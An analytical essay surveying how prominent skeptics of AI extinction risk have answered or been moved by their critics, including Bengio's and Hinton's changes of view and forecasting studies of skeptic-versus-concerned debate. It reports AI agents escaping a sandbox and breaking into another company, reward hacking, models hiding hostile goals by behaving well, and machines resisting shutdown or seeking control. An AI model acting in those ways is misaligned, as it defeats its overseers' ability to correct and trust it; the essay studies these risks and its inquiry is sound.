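In a February 2020 *MIT Technology Review* article on how to know whether AI is about to destroy civilization, Etzioni suggested watching for "canaries," named after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. His examples included programs that formulate their own learning problems, self-driving cars and AI doctors. He thought people needn't worry about superintelligence until such advances began to appear.

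Etzioni revised his argument between 2016 and 2020. He had based his reassurance on other people's guesses about when superintelligence would arrive, but in 2020 he named events, which he called canaries, that would count against him. This makes his position easier to check. But the canaries would only show that superintelligence is near, not whether it would be safe, a question Dafoe and Russell had said the survey left out. They also help only if they give people enough time to act, a point Russell also makes with his asteroid comparison.

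On the 2020 podcast, Russell said Etzioni and Mark Zuckerberg had also argued that anyone against AI is against safer cars and better medical decisions. Russell replied that a nuclear engineer who worries about a meltdown is not against electricity. He added that ignoring the risks could deprive people of the benefits, as he thinks happened with nuclear power after Chernobyl. Pinker drew the opposite lesson from the accident, because he thought exaggerated fear had kept countries from using a technology that would have slowed climate change.

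*AI could possibly end humanity* (Broad and Metz, September 2026) quoted Etzioni as saying, "We are very far away." He said that if asked to choose between worrying about an AI or a virus that escapes a laboratory and kills millions, he would choose the virus without hesitation.

That may be the right choice, but it ranks two dangers, and the lesser one could still be serious. They also overlap, because some people fear that AI will help unskilled but malicious people make viruses, as Broad and Metz point out. In the quoted remarks, Etzioni argued, as he had in 2016, that the danger from AI is far off. He didn't mention the canaries, but a few sentences in a newspaper are too little to show that he has abandoned them.

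### Ng asks the critics

Andrew Ng made his remark about overpopulation on Mars in 2015. Russell answered in 2019 that researchers are already spending huge sums to build more capable machines, so a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there. This is a good reply to the claim that the problem is too distant to work on, but it doesn't show that the problem will be hard to solve.

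In June 2023, shortly after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence warning about extinction, Ng publicly asked to talk to people who shared the concern. He wanted to understand how AI could cause human extinction. Few other skeptics have sought out their critics this way.

Ng spoke to Geoffrey Hinton, among others, and the two announced afterward what they had agreed on. Both thought that AI scientists should try to reach a consensus about the risks, as climate scientists have about warming, and that current models have some understanding of the world. The second point is significant because many people who dismiss the danger also say that the models understand nothing.

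Ng heard arguments that AI could cause human extinction and was not convinced. He wrote in his newsletter that they were vague and amounted to saying that it could happen. He said he could not prove that AI won't wipe out humanity, just as he could not prove that our radio signals won't attract hostile aliens.

Ng's Mars remark was about timing, but here he was arguing about the burden of proof. He is entitled to ask for a detailed scenario, and he may well have heard some poor ones. But Russell gives reasons why a machine with a badly chosen objective would resist correction, and one can dispute his premises without proving a negative. Nobody has a comparable account of why aliens would come.

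Ng later argued that fear of extinction was helping large companies win rules that would burden smaller rivals and open-source developers. In 2024 he opposed a California bill on the safety of advanced models. He thought governments should regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology. The harm done by bad rules is a legitimate concern, but it is a separate question from whether AI poses a risk of extinction.

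### Mitchell on goals and common sense

Melanie Mitchell's 2019 op-ed was partly a response to Russell's *Human Compatible*. Russell imagined a machine that is told to reduce carbon dioxide and does it by getting rid of people. Mitchell found it implausible that a machine could be smart enough to outwit humanity and still lack the common sense to see what people meant.

The standard reply, which Russell gave to Rodney Brooks, is that the machine might understand perfectly well and not care. Mitchell answered this in a 2021 paper, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, by questioning whether intelligence and goals can be independent of each other, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis requires. She argued that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests that pure reasoning can be separated from the emotions and culture that shape people's thinking and aims.

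Mitchell defends her position by disputing a premise that Pinker accepts. He told Russell in 2020 that what people want and how they get it are "two logically independent questions," and traced the idea to David Hume. Mitchell and Pinker are both skeptics, but they can't both be right about this. If Mitchell is right, a machine may have to acquire something like human values as it becomes more intelligent, whereas Pinker's view implies that it need not.

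Mitchell's evidence comes from people, and it may not apply to machines that acquire their abilities in other ways. Language models have picked up a great deal of common sense from text since 2021. They can usually explain what a user meant, yet they sometimes exploit loopholes in tests anyway. That counts against the idea that understanding people's intentions is enough to make a system follow them. She could answer that these models don't yet have the kind of understanding she meant.

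Mitchell faced critics in person at the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, where she and LeCun argued against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. Opposing the motion didn't require her side to show that AI is harmless, and she has often written about its present faults.

That spring Mitchell had also looked into a widely repeated claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing human extinction. She pointed out that it rested on 162 answers to one survey question. Her correction was fair, and it applies equally to the 80 answers behind Etzioni's article.

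In a 2024 column for *Science*, Mitchell again contrasted the view of intelligence as the pursuit of a goal with the view, held by many cognitive scientists, that it is more varied and more closely tied to a body and a society. She has kept the same position for several years and given further reasons for it.

### Brooks keeps score

Rodney Brooks wrote in 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He later argued that a program clever enough to cause trouble would understand the trouble it was causing. Russell answered that argument in 2019.

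Brooks is the only one of the five who has published a long list of dated predictions and promised to score them every year. The list, published on January 1, 2018, covers self-driving cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight, and he said he would score it every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will be 95. For each event he gave a year before which it wouldn't happen, a year by which it would, or "not in my lifetime." For example, he expected no robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048. He answered "not in my lifetime" for a robot that understands its own existence, or that of people, as well as a six-year-old does.

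The great strength of Brooks's scorecard is that it makes his mistakes easy to spot. If a laboratory demonstrates a convincing robot dog in 2031, he will have to mark himself wrong in public. Pinker's forecasts about language models came into dispute partly because they were scattered through emails and posts, which Alexander had to track down.

But the predictions cover what machines will be able to do and when people will adopt them. None covers what a very capable machine would do with a badly chosen objective, so however accurate they prove, they can't answer Russell or show whether Brooks is right that such a machine would be safe. The scorecard is a model of accountability for doubts about timing. To test doubts about danger in the same way, someone would have to record a prediction of what a machine with a given objective will do when people try to correct it, and then check.

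## Which skeptics revised their views or answered in detail?

The skeptics in the previous section, including Steven Pinker and Andrew Ng, have kept their main conclusion. As late as 2018, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were dismissing the fear that AI could end humanity, but both now warn that it could. A few other skeptics still think the danger is remote but have answered their critics at length.

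### Bengio before 2023

In a January 2016 interview, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, Knight (2016) asked Bengio whether an AI might start improving itself and become hard to control. "It's not how AI is built these days," Bengio said. He said machines improved very slowly, from millions of examples, and only in specialized ways. He worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs. A forum post about the interview, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, said he had "joined the ranks" of skeptics such as Ng and Yann LeCun.

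Two years later, in the interview book *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford (2018) asked Bengio about the warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. "I'm not concerned about these things," he replied. He called the scenarios science fiction and thought they drew attention away from killer robots and biased data, though he said things might be different in a few decades.

Both answers relied on the state of the technology at the time. Bengio did not claim that an intelligent machine would have no reason to seek power, or that engineers would be sure to give it safe objectives, so his reassurance could stop holding once the technology improved.

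### What changed his mind

Bengio had encountered the main counterargument by 2019, when he summarized the debate between LeCun and Stuart Russell. He had also read Russell's *Human Compatible* before it was published. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), he recalled that he understood the book's argument intellectually but "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally." He still believed that AI research was good for the world and that the existential danger was far in the future.

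When OpenAI released ChatGPT, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him. GPT-4 was visibly better at deliberate reasoning, an ability he had spent years trying to add to neural networks. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had achieved this mostly with more computing power and training. He cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He signed the letter calling for a pause, read more about safety, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

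He also admitted error more plainly than most people in this debate. He wrote, "I now believe that I was wrong and short-sighted" to ignore the harmful uses of his research, and said he had paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control.

Bengio mentions a grandchild, then 20 months old, whose future he could not stop thinking about. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he already knew some of the safety arguments but "didn't take it seriously until I started thinking about the future of my children." According to Time, his reaction to ChatGPT was "visceral," and he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

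By Bengio's own account, a new capability started the change in his views, and a personal consideration helped him act on it. Russell's argument seems to have mattered too. News that superintelligence is coming sooner should please someone who expects it to be safe, but it alarmed Bengio because he already had a reason to think it might not be.

Suppose a researcher thinks superhuman AI has a 5 percent chance of arriving within twenty years and, if it arrives, a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Her overall risk estimate is 1 percent. If she raises the 5 percent to 90 after seeing GPT-4, her estimate rises to 18 percent, even though she hasn't changed her mind about how dangerous the AI would be. If a colleague makes the same change to his forecast but thinks the AI would have only a one in ten thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, his estimate stays below 0.01 percent.

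In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive. If he described LeCun's view correctly, the same progress seems to have led all three to change their estimates but frightened only Bengio and Hinton.

### Bengio answers his old arguments

Bengio then began replying to the skeptics. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* presented a dialogue with an imaginary questioner who thinks there is no need to worry. A year later, in July 2024, his *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* answered thirteen objections, some of which he had once made himself.

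| Bengio before 2023 | Bengio in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Machines improve themselves very slowly and in specialized ways. | An AI as good as the best AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies and speed up the research. |
| The frightening scenarios don't fit the way engineers build AI. | Current methods might need only one more trick, while laws and treaties can take decades. |
| Talk of distant risks distracts from present harms. | Nobody asks people to stop discussing climate change for the sake of child laborers. |

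Bengio's best reply concerns the argument that companies will build only well-behaved AI. Engineers give a machine a goal, which he calls *G*, and a written description, *S*, of what it must not do. If the machine can easily reach *G* within the rules, there is no problem. For example, an AI that manages apartments and has to raise income by 3 percent can charge new tenants slightly more. If the owner demands 40 percent, the AI has a reason to search tenancy law for gaps and add charges, such as a fee for using the stairs. Bengio doubts that anyone can write an *S* without gaps, and he thinks a superintelligence would find more of them than the best team of lawyers. LeCun had heard a similar objection from Russell, but Bengio's version also explains why a machine might behave perfectly for years and then stop when its task got harder.

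Bengio also disputes the idea that good AIs will defeat bad ones, which LeCun has defended since 2016. He argues that an attacker can choose a weapon that favors attack. It could develop a virus in secret and release it all at once, leaving the defenders to look for a cure while people die. This is a serious problem for LeCun's police-like machines, but how serious depends on the weapon, since defenders can sometimes repair software much faster than they can vaccinate a country.

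Elsewhere in the essay, Bengio relies heavily on the burden of proof. He wants "very strong evidence" before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about, and he calls it an indisputable fact that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence behave as intended. A skeptic can accept that fact and still think researchers will learn how in time. Bengio answers the comparison with Pascal's wager, in which a huge enough loss justifies any precaution, by citing a survey in which the median AI researcher gave extinction-level harm a 5 percent chance. That is a good answer if the respondents had thought about the question. Bengio grants that such figures should not determine policy on their own.

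Bengio has since become more hopeful. The Singju Post's introduction to a February 2026 interview describes his move from deep anxiety to work on systems that are "safe by design." He wants to start from AI that is not an agent. LeCun also trusts in a better design, but Bengio does not treat an unbuilt design as a reason to stop worrying.

### Hinton compares two kinds of computer

Hinton sounded calmer about AI in his 2018 interview with Ford than he did in interviews five years later. He thought a machine might pass a two-hour Turing test, holding a conversation as well as a person, in 10 to 100 years. He said people should worry about a global nuclear war or a graduate student making a deadly virus, existential threats he called "much bigger than AI," rather than about ultra-intelligent systems.

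Geoffrey Hinton had long believed that machine intelligence could not surpass biological intelligence, according to the New Statesman. In May 2023 he left Google and told an interviewer that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become smarter than people (Fortune, 2023).

The main reason Hinton gave was that digital machines can share what they learn. Many copies of a model can study different things and pool the results. In Fortune's account, he compared this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. By contrast, Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he told a conference that teaching someone quantum mechanics is "a long, painful process."

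Bengio, who found this persuasive, adds that speech carries about 39 bits per second. A model with a trillion connection strengths, stored at 16 bits each, holds 16 trillion bits. Conveying them by speech would take about 13,000 years, while a data link of 100 gigabits per second could copy them in under three minutes. The comparison somewhat overstates the human disadvantage, because people can explain an idea without transferring everything in their brains. But it shows why a machine can learn less from each example than a person does and still end up knowing more.

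By 2018, Hinton already held most of the premises behind his later change of view. He told Ford that very advanced AI would consist of communities of systems, because a community can see more data than an individual, and that one person cannot give another the connection strengths in his brain. Five years later, when models such as GPT-4 were starting to reason about everyday matters, he drew a new conclusion from those facts. Both the models' new capability and his own argument about hardware led him to it. As a result of the change, he also spoke of regretting his life's work.

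Hinton's view of the danger itself changed less. In 2015 Raffi Khatchadourian reported in *The New Yorker* that Hinton did not expect human-level AI for decades but already doubted whether less intelligent beings could control more intelligent ones. In 2023 Hinton told Brown's conference audience that once people let machines create their own subgoals, the machines would realize that "getting more control is a very good subgoal." He told Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, that nobody knows how to prevent them from wanting it. The subgoal argument is instrumental convergence, which Russell had pressed on LeCun. Nothing in Hinton's explanation suggests that he had once rejected it, so calling him a convert from skepticism is only partly right.

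### Marcus and Chollet

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of large language models, surprised some readers in March 2023 by signing the same open letter as Bengio. In an essay that month, *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he explained that his beliefs had not changed and that he still thought language models were a poor route to general intelligence. He feared what people would do with unreliable systems that millions were already using, and he thought those systems could cause a disaster without being clever.

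He did later revise his view of the danger. In July 2025 he published *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, using the field's slang for the probability of a catastrophe. He still thought extinction unlikely, as he long had, because people are varied, resourceful and spread across the planet, but watching how Elon Musk ran his AI company had made him more pessimistic. He changed his view because he had seen a powerful developer behave recklessly, not because of a rebuttal or a new capability. Pinker made a similar admission about the industry a year later.

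François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles that test whether AI can solve unfamiliar problems, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that he had shortened his estimate of the time to general AI from about ten years to about five, because models had begun to adapt to new problems. In 2017 he had argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so a machine could not make itself ever more intelligent by thinking alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a long reply within days.

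Chollet changed his forecast in response to an AI capability, but the new forecast doesn't affect his 2017 argument. Someone can expect human-level machines by 2030 and still doubt that they will quickly become far more capable than people.

### The skeptics who left the list

Leaving out these cases makes skeptics look less responsive as a group. Suppose ten well-known researchers publicly doubt that AI could end humanity, and over the next few years their critics persuade four of them, who admit they were wrong. A journalist who then wants to interview a skeptic will call one of the other six. Someone who studies only those six will find no concessions and may decide that skeptics never listen, although four of the original ten conceded.

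People who concede the whole argument stop being skeptics, so a list of skeptics compiled afterward excludes them. It can still include people who conceded a premise but kept their conclusion, as Pinker did. The apparent stubbornness of these six therefore doesn't show how often skeptics change their minds.

A fairer method is to choose the group first and follow everyone in it. Ford's book offers a rough starting point, because in 2018 he interviewed LeCun, Ng, Oren Etzioni, Rodney Brooks, Marcus, Bengio and Hinton. Two of the seven, Bengio and Hinton, now warn of human extinction. If Hinton doesn't count as a skeptic because of his earlier pessimism, the figure is one in six. This group can't establish a rate, because it is small and was chosen by someone who already knew who had changed their views. But it does include people who changed their views, whom we would miss by looking only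 at the five who remain skeptics.

The correction can go too far. Bengio had Russell's argument for four years before he changed his view, so his case shows openness to evidence more clearly than openness to rebuttal. Journalists are also more likely to write about a researcher who changes their mind than about one who hears the arguments and remains unworried. And the group warning about extinction loses members in the same way, since people who stop worrying about it are soon no longer counted in that group.

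### Narayanan and Kapoor meet the authors of AI 2027

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

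They separate what a system can do from the power people give it. A company can limit an AI's access to the minimum its job requires, monitor it, and install the equivalent of circuit breakers, without first making sure that its goals are good. Their reply to the paperclip story adds a step to the safe-objectives argument. Before anyone trusted a system with important decisions, it would have to do well at less important ones, and a machine that took its orders absurdly literally would fail at those.

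The extra step works well for a stupid machine, but less well for one that behaves properly only when the stakes are low. Narayanan and Kapoor know this objection and regard such deception as an engineering problem for developers to detect before and after release.

Their essay appeared within two weeks of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own research and may kill everyone. The *AI 2027* team and Scott Alexander replied that July in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argued that people were already adopting AI much faster than the electricity comparison suggests, often without waiting for institutional approval. They saw no reason for AI's abilities to level off just above the human level, and doubted that ordinary security measures would contain a system far more capable than the people running it.

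Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They said that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable, and that trying a chatbot is very different from reorganizing a hospital around one. That answers the point about fast adoption, because the two sides had been measuring different things. They also warned that the two outlooks were hard to combine, since each rests on its own set of assumptions about how technology works.

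In November the two sides nevertheless published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI," roughly a system that can do almost anything people can, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, AI should not control critical systems, and a secret attempt to automate AI research would be bad.

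Narayanan and Kapoor revised their view, or at least made one of its conditions explicit. "AI is a normal technology" became "AI is a normal technology until it can do almost everything." With that condition, the two sides disagree mainly about when such a system will appear and how quickly it would gain power. The condition also means that new capabilities could weaken their argument more than Pinker's, which is supposed to hold however intelligent the machine becomes.

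The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control. OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox, the sort of ordinary safeguard the two recommend. Their view implies that the sandbox should have been better and the agents should have had less access. That is sensible advice, but companies would have to follow it even when a rival might not.

### Barnett and colleagues look for an argument to answer

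Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) begin *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* with the sentence "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world." The three founded Mechanize, a company that builds environments for training AI and hopes to automate most work. Their financial stake is a reason to check their claims, but not to assume they are false.

They complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that everyone worried about AI accepts. So they respond to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which they consider the closest thing to such a text. They quote it at length and also respond to its online appendix, which is more than most skeptics have done with any critic.

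Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives an AI strange preferences that nobody chose, much as evolution gave people a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues make four main objections.

- The book offers almost no experimental evidence. Its examples of "alien" behavior, such as cheating, flattery and antisemitism, are things people do.
- Millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. If good behavior can't count against the theory, nothing can.
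- Evolution can adjust only the genes, while training adjusts every connection in the network, so engineers have much finer control.
- Machines will pass through many stages between harmless and all-powerful, and engineers can correct them along the way.

Someone else copied the essay to the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers argued about it for months. One reader agreed that there is no single text but said critics could read several and answer the best version of the argument. The same reader thought "alien" was irrelevant, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous, as would any machine whose goals left out much of what people want. Another reader objected that critics who repair the argument enough end up answering a view that Yudkowsky and Soares don't hold.

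Barnett and colleagues were right to answer an actual book rather than an imaginary composite. But their essay doesn't discuss Russell's argument about subgoals, which doesn't depend on AI having alien preferences, so refuting Yudkowsky and Soares would not refute Russell. Russell could likewise complain that his own opponents disagree with one another, since Pinker thinks goals are independent of intelligence and Melanie Mitchell thinks they aren't.

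The most interesting objection concerns good behavior. In a passage-by-passage reply, LessWrong user S.K. argued that no current model could take over or survive without people, so a model that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying. How strongly good behavior counts against hidden hostile goals therefore depends on how likely hostile models are to lie low. Suppose you start with a 50 percent estimate that today's models have such goals. If hostile models would lie low 95 percent of the time, good behavior should lower your estimate only to about 49 percent. If they would lie low 10 percent of the time, it should lower your estimate to about 9 percent.

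If hostile and friendly models would behave almost identically today, then their behavior can neither refute nor support Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need other evidence, and Barnett and colleagues were right to ask for it. One reader answered that a logical argument is evidence too, and that when researchers produce bad behavior in an experiment, skeptics dismiss the experiment as artificial.

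A different reader agreed with the skeptics that Yudkowsky doesn't deserve credit for foreseeing how current models cheat. In a 1998 paper, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a target but forgot to penalize it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point, collecting the reward on every lap. If engineers knew about such failures in the 1990s, predicting more of them took no special insight. The example is also evidence against the view that only fools write bad objectives.

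A reader pointed out that although engineers can adjust every connection during training, they do it with a simple score and a simple rule, both short enough to fit in a genome. They can still train a model badly if the score measures too little of what they want. This only partly weakens the claim about fine control, because language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains far more information about what people want than a single score could.

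Barnett and colleagues draw a comparison with humans, arguing that a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will almost certainly condemn it too. S.K. replied with the example of extramarital sex, which whole societies have both condemned and practiced. Upbringing may therefore predict what people will say more reliably than what they will do.

The essay did anticipate one thing about the following year when it named reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the task properly, among the most plausible future risks. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how their scorer worked. Barnett and colleagues had contrasted such familiar faults with stories of catastrophe. In July 2026 such a fault led hundreds of agents to break into another company, so the two may be harder to separate than the essay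 suggests.

### Thorstad on runaway intelligence

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has published his arguments in journals, which is slower but allows referees to insist that he address objections. Besides his criticism of the power-seeking theorems, his main contribution to this debate is *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, which disputes the idea that a self-improving AI would quickly become far more intelligent than people. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay noted that Thorstad was also writing a series of posts about Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

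He argues that such a large claim needs strong evidence, and that several things tend to slow growth: good ideas become harder to find, one lagging part holds up the rest, physical resources run out, and better hardware brings less than proportional gains in intelligence. For example, sustaining the steady doubling of computer chip density takes about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also examines the arguments of David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, the two philosophers who have defended the hypothesis most carefully, and finds that neither provides strong enough evidence for it.

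The obvious reply is that AI could supply the extra researchers. Suppose each doubling of an AI's ability doubles the research it can do per month, and the first doubling takes twelve months. If each doubling requires one and a half times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and progress accelerates. If each requires two and a half times as much, the second takes fifteen months, the third takes nearly nineteen, and progress slows even though the AI keeps getting smarter.

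The hundreds of thousands of AI copies that Bengio describes matter only if their number grows faster than the difficulty of research. Thorstad has good historical grounds for expecting that difficulty to grow quickly, but past researchers could not copy themselves, so history is a limited guide. If Thorstad is right, people would have more time to notice a dangerous machine and correct it, though they would still need to know how to do so.

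## Do structured discussions move skeptics more than published rebuttals do?

A researcher who still believes that people can simply switch off a dangerous AI may have studied the counterarguments and found them weak, or may never have come across them. The public record shows which is true for a few people, such as LeCun and Pinker, who argued with Russell at length. To find out about most others, researchers have to ask them, and several have done so by presenting the arguments and recording people's reactions.

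None of these studies gave some skeptics a discussion and others a published reply, so a direct comparison isn't possible, but the results don't show a clear advantage for discussion. Two months of argument between skeptical forecasters and worried experts barely changed either group's views, and reading a short passage barely changed the views of AI researchers. The clearest shift was in the audience at a public talk, mostly among people who knew little about the subject.

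### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022. According to Rose Hadshar and the institute, the 169 forecasters included 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. They deliberated in four stages and had incentives to share persuasive arguments.

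By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much. They often agreed about the near future, and sometimes both were wrong. The experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

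Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. The institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject.

### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the second attempt, which ran in April and May 2023, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The skeptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The organizers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

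The participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side to summarize each other's views and look for questions whose answers might change their minds. Moderators stepped in when a few exchanges turned combative. The skeptics had extra preparation, including essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this may be the most important century in history, and sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere.

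Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years.

| | Skeptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate, before and after | 0.10% → 0.12% | 25% → 20% |
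| Mean estimate, before and after | 0.54% → 0.46% | 28.4% → 23.8% |
| Raised their estimate | 5, plus 1 who corrected a typing error | 0 |
| Lowered their estimate | 4 | 6 |

The skeptics' median estimate rose slightly while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved toward the other side. The concerned group's estimates did fall, but the arguments may have had little effect. Of the six who lowered their estimates, three cited how seriously governments and the public had begun to take AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, which could have come from the debate.

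### Which side was more stubborn?

The concerned group's median and the skeptics' median each moved by a fifth of its starting value. In percentage points, the concerned group's median moved 5 points and the skeptics' moved 0.02, but that comparison is unfair to the skeptics, because someone who starts at 0.10 percent would have to multiply their estimate by about fifty to move 5 points.

The concerned group initially gave a 25 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 3, while the skeptics gave a 0.10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 999. The concerned group's odds were therefore 333 times the skeptics' at the start, and still about 208 times as high at the end.

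There was also no reason to expect the skeptics to make large changes. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 0.1 percent today but thinks there is a 30 percent chance that further discussion will raise her estimate to 1 percent. Even if it would otherwise fall to zero, her average future estimate is 0.3 percent, so her estimate today should be at least that. To be consistent, she can give herself at most a 10 percent chance of reaching 1 percent. Skeptics would therefore usually change their estimates only slightly, whether or not they are open to persuasion.

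The recruiting also favored people who were unlikely to change their minds. A superforecaster whom the experts had persuaded in 2022 would no longer have had an estimate below 1 percent, and so could not have joined the skeptical group. The concerned group included people who worked on AI safety. A critic who calls the skeptics closed-minded because their estimates changed little has to say much the same of the concerned participants. The skeptics also put in more than twice as many hours.

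### Understanding without agreement

Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether the two groups had simply misunderstood each other. At the end, they asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side, and participants' summaries of the other side's case mostly matched the arguments that side gave. One skeptic, whom they call Blake, even matched the other side's tone. Writing as a concerned participant, Blake complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness" and said they had given no convincing reason to stop worrying about instrumental convergence.

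The skeptics therefore knew of the rebuttal Russell had used against LeCun. They accepted that a machine might seek power as a means to other goals, but thought theory showed only that this was possible, not likely. They added that deception and violence take time and resources and expose a machine to retaliation, much as Zador had argued in 2019. Some expected that systems that learn from human data would also pick up human values.

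These are reasons to reject the rebuttal, and at least the one about likelihood is good. The concerned group answered that even a limited goal can give a machine such incentives, and that somebody will eventually build a machine with an unlimited goal. The second claim is another prediction, which the skeptics could also doubt.

Being able to summarize an argument is a fairly low standard of understanding, since a student can write down the steps of a proof without seeing why it works. Some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a deeper understanding might take longer. They consider the summaries moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main problem.

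### What would change their minds?

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. They turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which will have known answers by 2030. The table gives the median answers to five of them. The skeptics' median estimate of the risk of catastrophe, without assuming any particular answers to these questions, was about 0.1 percent, and the concerned group's was between 20 and 25 percent.

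| What might happen by 2030 | Chance, according to skeptics | Chance, according to concerned group | Skeptics' estimate of catastrophe if it happens | Concerned group's estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster from the tournament puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
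| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.10% | 6% |
| Experts whom the concerned group chooses accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.10% | 2% |
| The US requires testing of AI systems before release | 10% | 80% | 0.10% | 21% |

The two groups disagreed most about whether the United States would require testing, but learning the answer would hardly change either group's view of the danger.

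The question about evaluators did the most to bring the groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues use Blake, at 0.2 percent, and a concerned participant they call Yael, at 22.9 percent, as a typical pair. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5 percent and Blake would hardly move, so the gap would widen. If they found none by the end of 2030, Yael would fall to 19.4 percent. Both thought the second outcome more likely, so they could expect the gap to shrink by only about 5 percent.

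Most of that narrowing would come from worried people becoming less worried after several uneventful years. It would therefore be weak evidence that skeptics respond to criticism, though it is a fair test of whether their critics respond to evidence.

The result also depends on what "evade shutdown" means. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the project asked whether it would be enough for copies of a model to restart one another, or whether the model would have to break into secure, private computing clusters. The reader thought breaking in would take a team of human engineers. If a model's copies only restarted one another, the two sides might disagree in 2031 about whether it had evaded shutdown.

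The skeptics said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory, but they didn't accept every demonstration. One question was whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing instrumental subgoals. The skeptics gave this a 14 percent chance and the concerned group 65 percent, but the median member of each group said the answer would not change their estimates. One concerned participant thought such examples would be easy to produce, and a skeptic had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have one. The skeptics may have objected to this particular question rather than to the evidence in general, since related questions about dangerous power-seeking did affect their estimates.

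### Why so little changed

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: too little engagement, different expectations for the next few years, different expectations for the distant future, and different worldviews. They found some evidence against too little engagement. Expectations for the next few years explained little, because answers to even the best short-term questions would close only about a twentieth of the gap.

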